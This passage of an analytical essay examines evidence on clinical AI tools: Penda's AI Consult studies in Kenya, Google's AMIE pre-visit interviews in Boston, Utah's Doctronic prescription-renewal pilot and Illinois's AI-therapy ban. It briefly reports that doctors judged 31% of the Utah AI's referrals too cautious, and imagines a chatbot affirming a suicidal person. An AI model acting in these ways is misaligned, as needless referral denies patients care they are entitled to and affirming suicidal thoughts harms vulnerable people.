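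The same doubt applies to the main result, because the raters judged records and never saw the patients. The tool encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes had a median of 600 characters, compared with 490 for clinicians without it. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where it is hardest to distinguish a better conversation from a fuller note. Two physicians who rated the same record agreed only modestly more often than they would by chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to want independent confirmation.

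Penda also phoned patients about a week after their visits. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda had answers for fewer than 40% of visits.

### A trial that followed the patients

A team that included three of the first study's authors from Penda then ran a trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, to measure what happened to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial was cluster-randomised, meaning the researchers randomly assigned clinicians rather than individual patients. Of 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics, 52 had AI Consult and 51 did not. The team enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

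The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or hospital care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI |
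|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% (94 of 4,654) | 2.2% (102 of 4,693) |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.4% (17 patients) | 0.3% (14 patients) |
| Correct antibiotic decision for patients with fever | 46% | 42% |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in young children assessed for it | 36% | 38% |
| Median patient satisfaction, out of 5 | 4 | 4 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. In the first row, the raw percentage of treatment failures was slightly higher with AI. In the main analysis, the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians and estimated that the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

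The reversal probably comes from an uneven mix of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the non-AI group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If patients at clinics like Zimmerman were more likely to have a treatment failure for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The "23% decrease in treatment failures" that NPR reported is the adjusted estimate, and the trial did not establish that there was any decrease.

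The records did improve, as in the first study. The panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only about 20% of these alerts, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. The panel considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified, so better use of the same software might have produced a larger effect.

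Agweyu and colleagues concluded that the tool was safe. They found no serious harm caused by it, but they note that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

### How errors can fall without a visible benefit

The two studies are compatible, and the trial's own figures show why. Suppose that treatment errors caused every treatment failure, and that AI Consult reduced both by 13%. This is generous to the tool, because some patients get worse even after perfect treatment. The failure rate would then fall from 2% to about 1.75%:

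0.02 × (1 − 0.13) ≈ 0.0175

In a group of 4,693 patients, that is about 12 fewer failures. But when each group has about 100 failures, the totals can easily differ by about 14 by chance. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, or about 47 fewer failures, so it was likely to miss the modest benefit that the first study suggested.

The trial's planners wanted an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and they allowed for similarities between patients of the same clinician. Under the same assumptions, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.75% would take about 139,000 patients, roughly 14 times as many as the trial enrolled. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, gave NPR the same figure for how many people it would take to detect a meaningful difference.

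Treatment failures are so much rarer than treatment errors because most illnesses seen in primary care clear up on their own. A patient with a cold who receives an unnecessary antibiotic has had the wrong treatment but will usually be well within a week. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) that when many patients need little care, even much better clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly.

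Some harm also appears too late for a 14-day study to detect. Untreated high blood pressure may lead to a stroke years later, and unnecessary antibiotics help resistant bacteria spread to other people. If Njeri had sent the baby home and his cold had cleared up, the study might well have recorded a success after a phone call on day 14.

The clinicians in the comparison group may also have been unusually good. Years earlier, Penda had built reminders for common conditions into its records. These reminders and other improvements raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. The trial began four days after the first study ended, in many of the same clinics, so some clinicians in the comparison group had probably already used AI Consult. If they had learned from it, their patients would have benefited too, making the difference between the groups smaller.

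A less favourable explanation is that the tool improved the notes much more than the care. Antibiotic decisions for fever did not improve, which supports this explanation, although that comparison involved only 315 patients. However, patients paid an average of about 15 cents less for antibiotics with AI, and that measure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the notes. The saving was larger than the language model's cost of 4 cents per patient, which excludes the cost of building the system and coaching staff.

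AI Consult probably improved care somewhat and had a small benefit within two weeks. Its value may lie mostly in rare, dangerous cases. Two patients died in the first study, an infant with low oxygen and a young adult with chest pain, and Penda's reviewers thought correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths. The tool had issued red alerts in both cases, but the young adult's clinician was in the group without access to them, and it is unclear whether the infant's clinician saw them.

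### What the patients knew

The trial provides almost no evidence about patients' trust or what they disclose. Patients in both groups heard beforehand that clinicians would use an AI tool, but they never saw it and did not know whether their own clinician had it. The trial therefore could not measure how people react when they know AI is involved in their care.

Denniston nevertheless said the trial showed that AI can work in clinics "without undermining patient trust". The researchers measured satisfaction in interviews with 826 patients, and it was the same in both groups. We would expect this if patients could not tell the groups apart. The result does show that the tool didn't make visits noticeably worse, for instance by making clinicians look at the screen more.

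Patient satisfaction can also be a poor measure of the quality of care. In the first study, patients whose clinician had prescribed inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones). A clinician who correctly follows an alert and refuses to prescribe an antibiotic may disappoint a patient who expects one.

Taboo topics must have come up often in the trial, because about 20% of the patients had a genitourinary or reproductive diagnosis. The tool could affect what these patients say, since an alert about a missing detail may prompt the clinician to ask another question. But neither study measured whether patients revealed more. The tool checks only what the clinician types, so it may show a green tick for a woman who hasn't told the clinician about a recent abortion.

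### When the alternative is no care

The scarcity argument is about people who can't reach a clinician, and AI Consult doesn't help them. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?*, Vota (2025) argues that in many low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) the real choice is between "AI-assisted care and no care at all". If so, it is unfair to reject an AI that does more good than harm just because a good doctor would do better.

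Vota wants AI to support health workers rather than replace them. A reader, Chris Zielinski, asked him what staff time AI saves if a physician must be present whenever someone uses it. In the AI Consult trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool, and in the first study clinicians with the tool spent about three minutes longer on each visit. The tool may improve care, but there is no sign that it lets a clinical officer see more patients. To reach people who have no clinician, AI has to do some of the work alone.

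Some evidence suggests that it could. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* compared AI models with clinicians on written cases from Kenyan primary care. The models' answers were more accurate and safer, and they cost less than 2 cents per case, compared with $3.35 for a clinician's. But in those cases, someone had already taken the history and examined the patient. The AI could suggest checking the heart of Njeri's patient only because someone had measured his heart rate, and a person had to use a stethoscope to hear the whoosh.

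Comparing AI with no care is also right for fewer people than the shortage of doctors suggests, because clinical officers and nurses treat many patients who never see a doctor. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in poorer countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. For them the problem was the quality of care, and a tool like AI Consult is a more natural answer to that than an AI working alone. The scarcity argument is strongest for the other 40%.

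Even where there is no clinician, patients need more than advice. In their safety review, Agweyu and colleagues stress that Penda's clinicians could act on the AI's suggestions because they had medicines, laboratories and specialists to refer patients to. A village without a clinician is likely to lack most of these. An AI that correctly flags pneumonia does little good if the nearest antibiotics are a day's journey away, although the warning may persuade the family to go. The AI could also do harm by wrongly reassuring people who would otherwise have gone.

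### Machines for the poor and doctors for the rich

The main moral objection to the scarcity argument is that following it could create two tiers of care, in which poor patients see machines and rich patients see clinicians. Clinicians are scarce partly because of decisions about training and pay. If an AI consultation costs 2 cents, a government has less reason to spend money changing those decisions, and AI meant as a temporary substitute may become permanent.

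A plan in California shows that this could happen even where there are many doctors. Kendall (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Make Homeless Californians Healthier?* that Akido Labs planned to use AI with homeless people in the San Francisco Bay Area. The AI gives outreach workers questions to ask, then suggests diagnoses, tests and medicines, and a doctor signs off remotely. The AI's role is complementary because a doctor approves its suggestions, but the patient never meets the doctor. The Bay Area is one of the richest places in the world, so the scarcity is mostly about who gets a doctor's time. Akido would reply that the system lets doctors see more patients, and that without it someone living on the street may well get no care.

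AI Consult is evidence that AI need not divide patients in this way. Penda's patients kept their clinician and gained a second check for a few cents, which could narrow the gap between a clinical officer's care and a doctor's. But Penda is a private and fairly well-equipped network, so its results do not show how a poor public health service would use the same technology.

Two-tier care would also matter less if AI care were just as good, and poor patients might even get more accurate diagnoses than they do now. But they would still lose the physical examination and a person who is accountable for mistakes. They would also have less choice than rich patients, who could pay to see someone else if they disliked the AI.

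The objection is a good reason for governments to keep training and hiring clinicians, but not to deny AI to people who have no clinician today. Requiring a clinician to approve every AI decision would in practice ban AI in places without clinicians. Without that requirement, someone else has to check that the AI is safe, and Kenya may not be ready to do so, because its medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its responsibility. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital, told NPR that even approved AI can cause harm, "so oversight has to stay active."

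Governments can measure whether AI is displacing clinicians. A health ministry that allows AI to work alone in villages without a clinic could publish how many clinicians it employs in those districts each year, and how many of the people the AI refers see a clinician. If both numbers fall, those who objected that AI would displace clinicians were right.

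## Google's AMIE in Boston: an AI interview before the doctor's visit

Unlike Penda's patients, who never saw AI Consult, patients in Boston talked to the AI themselves. Google's chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviewed them by text up to five days before an appointment, and their doctor received the conversation. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 patients at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The interviews went safely under close supervision, and patients' attitudes to AI improved. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the interviews made the visits better.

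### How the interview works

The patients had booked urgent care visits, which at this clinic are prompt appointments for new, non-emergency problems. AMIE runs on Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models, with detailed instructions but no extra medical training. As the patient types, it keeps a summary, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, and uses these to choose the next question. It then repeats the patient's account back and asks for corrections. Finally, it names some possible diagnoses and, if the patient asks, next steps to discuss with the doctor.

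A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen, with their camera and microphone off. This supervisor had to stop the chat if someone was in immediate danger, if the AI seriously upset the patient, if its answers could cause harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. A different doctor then saw the patient and could read a summary and the full transcript of the chat.

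Like PreA, AMIE replaces the clinician in taking the history and complements the clinician in making the final diagnosis. It is also the first to tell the patient what might be wrong, which a clinician would normally do. The study saved no medical labour overall, because each patient needed one doctor to watch the chat and another for the visit.

### Who took part, and two patients who had to stop

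The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits between April and November 2025, and 140 patients agreed by phone to take part. Of these, 114 began a chat, 100 finished it and 98 went on to see the doctor. One of the two who missed the visit had recovered. The other was outside Massachusetts, so state law did not allow her telehealth appointment.

Technical failures and departures from the study's rules ended 12 of the 14 incomplete chats. The other two matter more for disclosure. The researchers had excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose complaint concerned mental health, but one patient raised a pregnancy-related matter during the chat and another raised a mental health problem. In both cases, the reason the clinic had recorded for the visit was not the one the patient wanted to discuss.

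Two patients are too few to show that people tell a chatbot what they hide when booking an appointment, and both might have told the doctor the same thing in person. Still, the study's rules removed them just when their conversations became relevant to taboo topics. Some sensitive complaints remained in the study, as seven of the 98 patients had a diagnosis in the category of vaginal discharge and sexually transmitted infections, but Brodeur and colleagues did not analyse their chats separately.

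### Safe with a doctor watching

No supervisor had to stop a chat. That is encouraging, but if the true rate of dangerous chats were 3 in 100, a study of this size would still have about a 5% chance of including none.

Brodeur and colleagues describe three times when supervisors stepped in without stopping the chat. One asked more about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the later version in *The Lancet*, reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats. Without a supervisor, these patients would have had to wait until their visit, up to five days later, for those corrections and additions.

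Clinic staff had also screened out anyone who needed emergency care, so the study did not test whether AMIE could recognise a patient who can't wait for the appointment. That may be the most important safety skill for an AI that interviews patients at home.

### AMIE's diagnoses and the doctors' plans

Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's answers read the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list contained it, or something very close, in 88 of 98 cases (90%). It was among the first three suggestions in 73 cases and at the top in 55.

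In 52 of the cases, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so AMIE was scored against a doctor's judgement. That doctor may have read AMIE's list before the visit and been swayed by it, which would make AMIE look more accurate than it was. AMIE did score somewhat higher in these cases, though it also did well in the 46 where a test had confirmed the diagnosis.

AMIE's confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right, because it grew during the conversation even when the diagnosis was wrong. This weakens the case for having doctors concentrate on cases where the AI is unsure, since they could not have used AMIE's confidence to find the right ones.

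The researchers also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the doctors who saw the patients. For each case, AMIE had written a plan for tests and treatment that neither the patient nor the doctor saw. Panels of three physicians rated both versions without being told which was AMIE's. The table shows how many of the 98 cases received the top mark.

| What the physicians rated | AMIE | Doctors |
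|---|---|---|
| List of possible diagnoses | 59 | 66 |
| Plan suits the patient's problem | 64 | 74 |
| Plan is safe | 86 | 87 |
| Plan is practical | 73 | 91 |
| Plan is good value for money | 66 | 86 |

Only the differences in practicality and value for money were statistically significant. When the physicians compared the two plans directly, they preferred the doctor's in 26 cases and AMIE's in 25, and called the rest equal.

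The doctors had examined the patient or spoken to them by video, and they could read the medical records. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) suggests that this is why their plans were cheaper and more practical. For example, someone who can look into a sore ear needs fewer tests to diagnose it. In a simulated study with actors playing the patients, however, AMIE matched 21 primary care doctors on overall management and wrote plans that were more precise and closer to guidelines, according to *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health* (Schaekermann, 2026).

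Many of the Boston doctors had also read AMIE's interview before making their own plans, so the comparison is partly between AI alone and doctors helped by the same AI. It can't show how well the doctors would have done by themselves. The blinding was also imperfect. Raters guessed the source in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were correct (59% of all cases), compared with the 50% expected by chance.

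### Did patients trust AI more afterwards?

Patients rated nine statements about AI on a five-point scale before the chat, after it, and again after seeing the doctor. The statements came from an existing questionnaire, the General Attitudes towards AI Scale. Some are about usefulness, such as being impressed by what AI can do, and others are about worries, such as AI being dangerous or making many errors. About 90% of the patients completed each survey.

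Patients' attitudes toward AI became more positive after the chat and remained so after the visit, with patients seeing AI as more useful and worrying about it less. Brodeur and colleagues plot the scores, but in the text they report only that the change was statistically significant (p < 0.001), not how many points it was. A p-value that low means that chance alone would rarely produce such a result, but it doesn't measure the size of the change.

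A small change can easily be significant when the same people answer twice. Suppose that 80 patients' scores rise by an average of 0.2 points on the five-point scale, and that individual changes typically differ from this average by 0.5 points. The average rise is then about 3.6 times its margin of chance variation:

0.2 ÷ (0.5 ÷ √80) ≈ 3.6

The rise of 0.2 has a p-value below 0.001, but it is equivalent to one patient in five moving up one step.

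None of the nine statements was about trust, although Google describes the result as an increase in trust. The researchers asked about trust directly only after the chat, so nobody knows whether it changed. Fewer than half of the patients agreed that the chatbot would keep their information confidential, and fewer than half agreed that it was honest and trustworthy. Few disagreed, and most said they would be happy to use it again. Patients' trust was lower than that of actors in earlier studies, who had no real secrets to protect.

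For disclosure, the answer about confidentiality probably matters more than the general improvement in attitudes, because someone who is impressed by AI and finds it useful for a sore throat may still not tell it about an affair.

Patients filled in the second survey after the supervisor had talked to them, answered their questions and corrected any errors, so some of the improvement may have come from a few minutes with a helpful doctor.

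### What patients and doctors said about the visit

The researchers interviewed 20 of the patients. Many had been sceptical at first but came to find AMIE empathetic and easy to understand. They liked organising their thoughts before a short appointment and giving the doctor more detail than a standard form allows. They also worried about privacy and about how AMIE would handle complex or dangerous problems.

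The finding most relevant to openness is that patients felt less of the intimidation and pressure they often feel in a clinic. That fits the prediction that people will tell a machine more. But Brodeur and colleagues report it as a comment on how AMIE gave information, and do not describe any patient revealing something they would have kept from a doctor. They also asked patients in a survey whether they had felt comfortable telling the AI about their symptoms, but do not report the answers.

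The researchers began interviewing patients right after the chat with AMIE because many people had dropped out before their interviews. Patients interviewed at that point had not yet seen the doctor, so they could not have described how AMIE affected the visit.

The ten doctors who had seen the most patients in the study said they could spend less time collecting facts and more time checking them and discussing what to do. Patients arrived with a clearer story, and the doctors felt they built rapport faster. They likened AMIE's notes to those of a third-year medical student. Some disliked getting the transcript outside their usual preparation time, because they then had to review the same patient more than once.

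The doctors' survey was also favourable, but it has large gaps. Doctors returned it for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those they had no chance to read AMIE's notes. In the remaining 44, they found the notes helpful 33 times and unhelpful four times. In 25 visits, they thought the chat had probably or definitely changed what they did. Doctors therefore reported that AMIE helped in only about a third of all the visits, and those who found it useful may have been more likely to return the form.

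The supervisors, unlike the other doctors, warned of anchoring, in which a doctor settles too early on a diagnosis that someone else has suggested. A patient who has read AMIE's list may do the same and describe only the symptoms that fit.

### What a comparison group would add

This was a single-arm study, meaning that every patient used AMIE. A doctor who says that a visit went better than usual is therefore comparing it with visits they remember. Even if the visits did go better, the AI might not be the reason, because spending ten minutes writing down symptoms on paper might organise a patient's thoughts just as well. A fair test would give some patients AMIE, some a written questionnaire and some neither, then compare what their doctors learned.

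The PreA trial in China did have a comparison group, and its patients rated communication with the doctor as easier. This makes the Boston doctors' accounts more believable, although the systems and settings differ. *The Lancet* published the Boston study in October 2026, and Google announced it in Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026). The headline is reasonable as a hypothesis, but Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam had written in March that the study could not support claims about how much AMIE improves on ordinary care.

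The patients were also volunteers, so people who dislike AI could decline to take part. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer and English as their main language, and they tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients. Recruitment was slow, so the researchers doubled the payment from $25 to $50. Of the volunteers, 38% used chatbots less than once a month or never, but even they had agreed to try the AI, so their improved attitudes may not carry over to patients whose clinic requires it.

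Every patient also knew that a doctor was watching and that another would see them afterward. In *The algorithm will see you now*, Wadley reports on a study in which US adults were more likely to trust and choose medical AI in scenarios where a clinician was present. The Boston patients may have felt at ease with AMIE partly because doctors were involved, and an AI working alone might not get the same reaction. But the doctors' involvement could also lead patients to disclose less, since they knew that two doctors could read whatever they told AMIE.

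Google paid for the study and employs many of its authors, which is another reason to want a larger trial, preferably one that outside researchers analyse.

### The trial with Included Health

Google is running a larger trial with Included Health, a US company that provides care online. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced the trial in February in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, and by June Google said that it had begun. The randomised trial recruits patients across the United States and compares AI with standard practice. Neither company had published results by early December 2026.

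A randomised comparison could show whether the AI itself improves care. Recruiting nationwide should show whether it works outside one teaching hospital. But the participants will still be volunteers, and because the care is online, the results may not apply to visits where a doctor examines the patient in person.

This study is easy to confuse with *SymptomAI*, another large study from Google Research, which randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five AI interviewers. That design can show which AI asks better questions, but not whether any of them is better than a doctor or nurse.

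Schaekermann and Chen say that the Included Health trial will assess how helpful and safe the AI is, but they do not mention disclosure. The researchers could measure disclosure at little extra cost by counting how often patients in each group mention topics such as missed medicines, alcohol or sexual symptoms.

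## Utah and Illinois: one state lets AI renew prescriptions, another bans AI therapy

In Boston, a doctor watched every chat patients had with AMIE. Utah plans to phase doctors out of a simpler task, renewing prescriptions. Since January 2026, people there have been able to renew any of about 190 medicines for $4 through a chatbot from the company Doctronic. Illinois, by contrast, banned AI from providing therapy in August 2025.

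In August 2026, a doctor still had to approve every renewal in Utah's programme, although it is known for letting AI prescribe without a doctor.

### How a renewal works

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules so that companies can test new technology. It published its contract with Doctronic as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), although the parties had signed it in October 2025. The contract sets out these steps:

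1. The chatbot tells the patient that it is an AI, how the company will use their data and how to complain to the state.
2. The patient proves their identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the name and reads the medicine and dose.
3. The software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national database. If the database shows a newer dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor.
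4. The chatbot asks whether the medicine is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests the patient should have had.
5. If the answers fit medical guidelines, the software sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. If they don't, or if they conflict, a doctor takes over.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a doctor.

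The list covers common drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and asthma, as well as antidepressants, contraceptive pills, blood thinners and sildenafil, a treatment for erectile dysfunction. The AI can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* adds that the programme excludes injections, ADHD medicines and drugs for pain management, though the list includes ordinary painkillers such as ibuprofen.

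Doctors do less checking in each phase of the programme:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check | Role of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Complementary |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Replacement |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards | Replacement |

Becker's Hospital Review reports that the threshold is 250 prescriptions for each class of medicine, rather than 250 patients in total. The drug list has at least nine classes, so doctors would have to approve at least 2,250 renewals before every class could leave the first phase. The AI completed fewer than 600 in the first nine months. At that rate, the first phase would last almost three years.

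### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Utah normally requires a licensed person to authorise a renewal. Under the agreement, the state's licensing division won't treat the AI's renewals as unlawful practice. It also accepts the chatbot's questions in place of the history-taking that its telehealth rules require, and exempts Doctronic's AI from the duty to keep a medical record and give the patient access to it.

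A patient may see a doctor's name on a renewed prescription even though that doctor made no decision about it. The division agreed not to discipline doctors just for being the named prescriber, as long as they have no direct contact with the patient.

The waiver doesn't affect privacy law or a patient's right to sue, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance. But winning a case could be hard. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Jaiswal and colleagues, who examined the company's terms of service. The terms deny that the service creates a doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and send disputes to individual arbitration instead of a court. The health law scholar Michelle Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not decided who is liable, mostly because nobody has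 brought them a case.

Fault is even harder to assign when a patient leaves out a symptom. Suppose a man taking blood pressure tablets has been feeling faint but doesn't mention it, and the AI renews the tablets. He then falls and breaks a hip. The company could argue that he withheld the symptom, and he could argue that the chatbot never asked about it clearly. Both sides would need a record of the conversation to settle this. Doctronic has to log each of the AI's decisions for review, so the evidence should exist, but the waiver removes one of the usual ways for a patient to get it.

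A company can reasonably be responsible for its AI's mistakes, but it shouldn't avoid that responsibility through terms that few patients read. Utah could require Doctronic, as a condition of the waiver, to accept liability for renewals no doctor approved, give patients their transcripts and let them go to court.

### Results from the first nine months

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, before accepting the other 9%. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% too cautious.

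Doctronic usually cites a higher agreement rate of 97%. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a second doctor reviewed the renewals the first had questioned, and that the 97% counts every renewal either doctor accepted. The second doctors apparently didn't review renewals the first had accepted, so they could only raise the figure. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

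The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the autumn figures, which Doctronic had given the state, and the radio station KUER made them public in October. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or about a quarter at most. This is consistent with the 72% from May, because a request can fail before the AI makes any recommendation, for example if the patient gives up or asks for a medicine that isn't on the list.

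In 13 of the renewals doctors reviewed, there were safety concerns and both doctors disagreed with the AI. If they reviewed all the completed renewals, that is a little over 2%, close to the 3% implied by the May figures. These disagreements don't mean patients were harmed, and the company reports no adverse events. But even if one renewal in 200 caused serious harm, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no cases in 600. Doctors also approved every renewal for at least the first seven months, so the lack of reported harm is weak evidence of how safe the AI would be alone.

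The state knows even less about the benefits. About three months after the launch, its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit. Some people told the state they liked the 24-hour service and the choice of languages. The state has since started its own review of the AI's decisions, using ten volunteer clinicians.

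### The medical board's objection and the replies

On 20 April 2026, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that people may otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's position is stricter than that of the AMA, which accepted in a later framework that individual tasks will change.

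The state refused the next day. In its *Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce wrote that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that the programme was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal. That review was a good reason not to stop the programme in April, but the reason no longer applies once doctors stop approving each renewal. The department did say that Doctronic must show consistent safety before moving to the next phase, and that the state can cancel the programme at any time. The AI office has since set up a working group with the board.

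Doctronic argues that delays also kill people. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, and that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription. Those figures imply about 37,500 deaths a year. But Pavelle's examples of friction include being unable to afford the medicine, which a faster renewal doesn't fix. A fairer estimate would count only deaths among people who stop taking a medicine because they can't get it renewed, and he gave no figure for those.

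Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Public Citizen, a consumer group that also wants the programme suspended, quotes a *New England Journal of Medicine* article saying the chatbot is probably a medical device under federal law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such devices but has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked for the agency's permission. The agreement makes the company responsible for getting any federal permits it needs, so the programme is at risk if the FDA decides to intervene.

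The agreement was for 12 months from late October 2025, and the state could extend it once by up to a year. On 19 November 2026, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available, which suggests that the state extended the agreement. Nonalgorithmic mentioned the later phases only as part of the design, so the AI may not yet have renewed any prescription by itself.

Meanwhile, Utah has approved other companies. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI. Legion's pilot covers some psychiatric medicines. Mello had warned that approval for one limited use could quickly lead to many others.

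### Is a renewal a form or a visit?

In its proposal to the state, Doctronic treats renewals mainly as paperwork, saying that clinicians often renew a prescription without contact with the patient or after a standard set of questions. Where that is true, the AI replaces little more than a clinician's sign-off, and its questions may give patients a better chance to mention a problem than they had before.

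Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the medical board, told the Associated Press, speaking for himself, that when he sees people after six months, he often finds that their health or situation has changed. The American College of Physicians (2026) warns that a refill request can be a sign that a condition is getting worse. Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises Mello's concern that patients who skip the visit also miss a chance for preventive care.

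Both descriptions are probably right for different patients, and the number of problems missed depends on how many there are of each:

problems missed = renewals × share that would have been visits × share of visits that reveal a new problem × share of those problems the chatbot misses

Suppose 20% of 1,000 renewals would otherwise have been doctor's visits, 10% of those visits would have revealed an important problem, and the chatbot misses half of these problems. It would then miss 10 problems (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5). If only 2% of the renewals would have been visits, it would miss one. These numbers are invented because nobody appears to have measured the real ones. The state would also need to know how many patients would have run out of medicine without the service.

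Doctors' agreement with the AI can't fill this gap, because in the May results they judged each renewal based on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient didn't mention chest pain to the AI, the doctor wouldn't know about it and would probably agree with the renewal. The benchmarks in the state's agreement cover how often doctors agree with the AI, referrals, speed and patient satisfaction, but not missed problems. To measure those, the state could randomly assign some requests to the chatbot and others to a short call with a nurse, then compare how many new problems each group reported and how many people needed hospital care within six months.

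The AI also relies more than a family doctor does on what patients say. Jaiswal and colleagues note that some medicines on the list, including levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests for safe use, and that nothing public shows that the AI can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. They write that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The chatbot can ask whether the patient has had the test, but the patient may not remember or may say yes just to get the medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered this problem in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which recommends encouraging access to health records without requiring it.

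AI renewal could make patients more or less likely to talk about taboo topics. A man may find it easier to ask a chatbot than a doctor for more sildenafil, and to admit that it has stopped working. But a woman renewing her contraceptive pill might tell a familiar nurse that her partner is violent, and she has little reason to mention it to a chatbot that asks only about the medicine and related health matters. The programme limits how many times patients can renew before they must see a clinician again, so it mostly delays these conversations.

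### Illinois and AI therapy

In therapy, the conversation is the treatment, so no simple administrative task can be separated from it. The law firm Hooper Lundy describes Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act as one of the first laws to explicitly prohibit AI in therapeutic decision-making.

The Illinois Act, as passed in 2025, allows AI to assist therapists but not to replace them. Only licensed professionals may provide or advertise therapy in the state, including therapy delivered through AI. A therapist may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. It may also help with scheduling, billing, notes and finding other services, but if a session is recorded or transcribed, the client must first consent in writing to this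 use of AI. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

There is a good case for regulating therapy more strictly than refills. A pharmacist can spot a wrong dose, but nobody else sees a private conversation in which a chatbot agrees with a suicidal person that their family would be better off without them. People in distress may also be less able to recognise bad advice. They tell therapists things that could lose them a job or end their marriage, and therapists have a professional duty to keep those things confidential. Patients can also complain about a licensed therapist to a body that can stop the therapist from practising.

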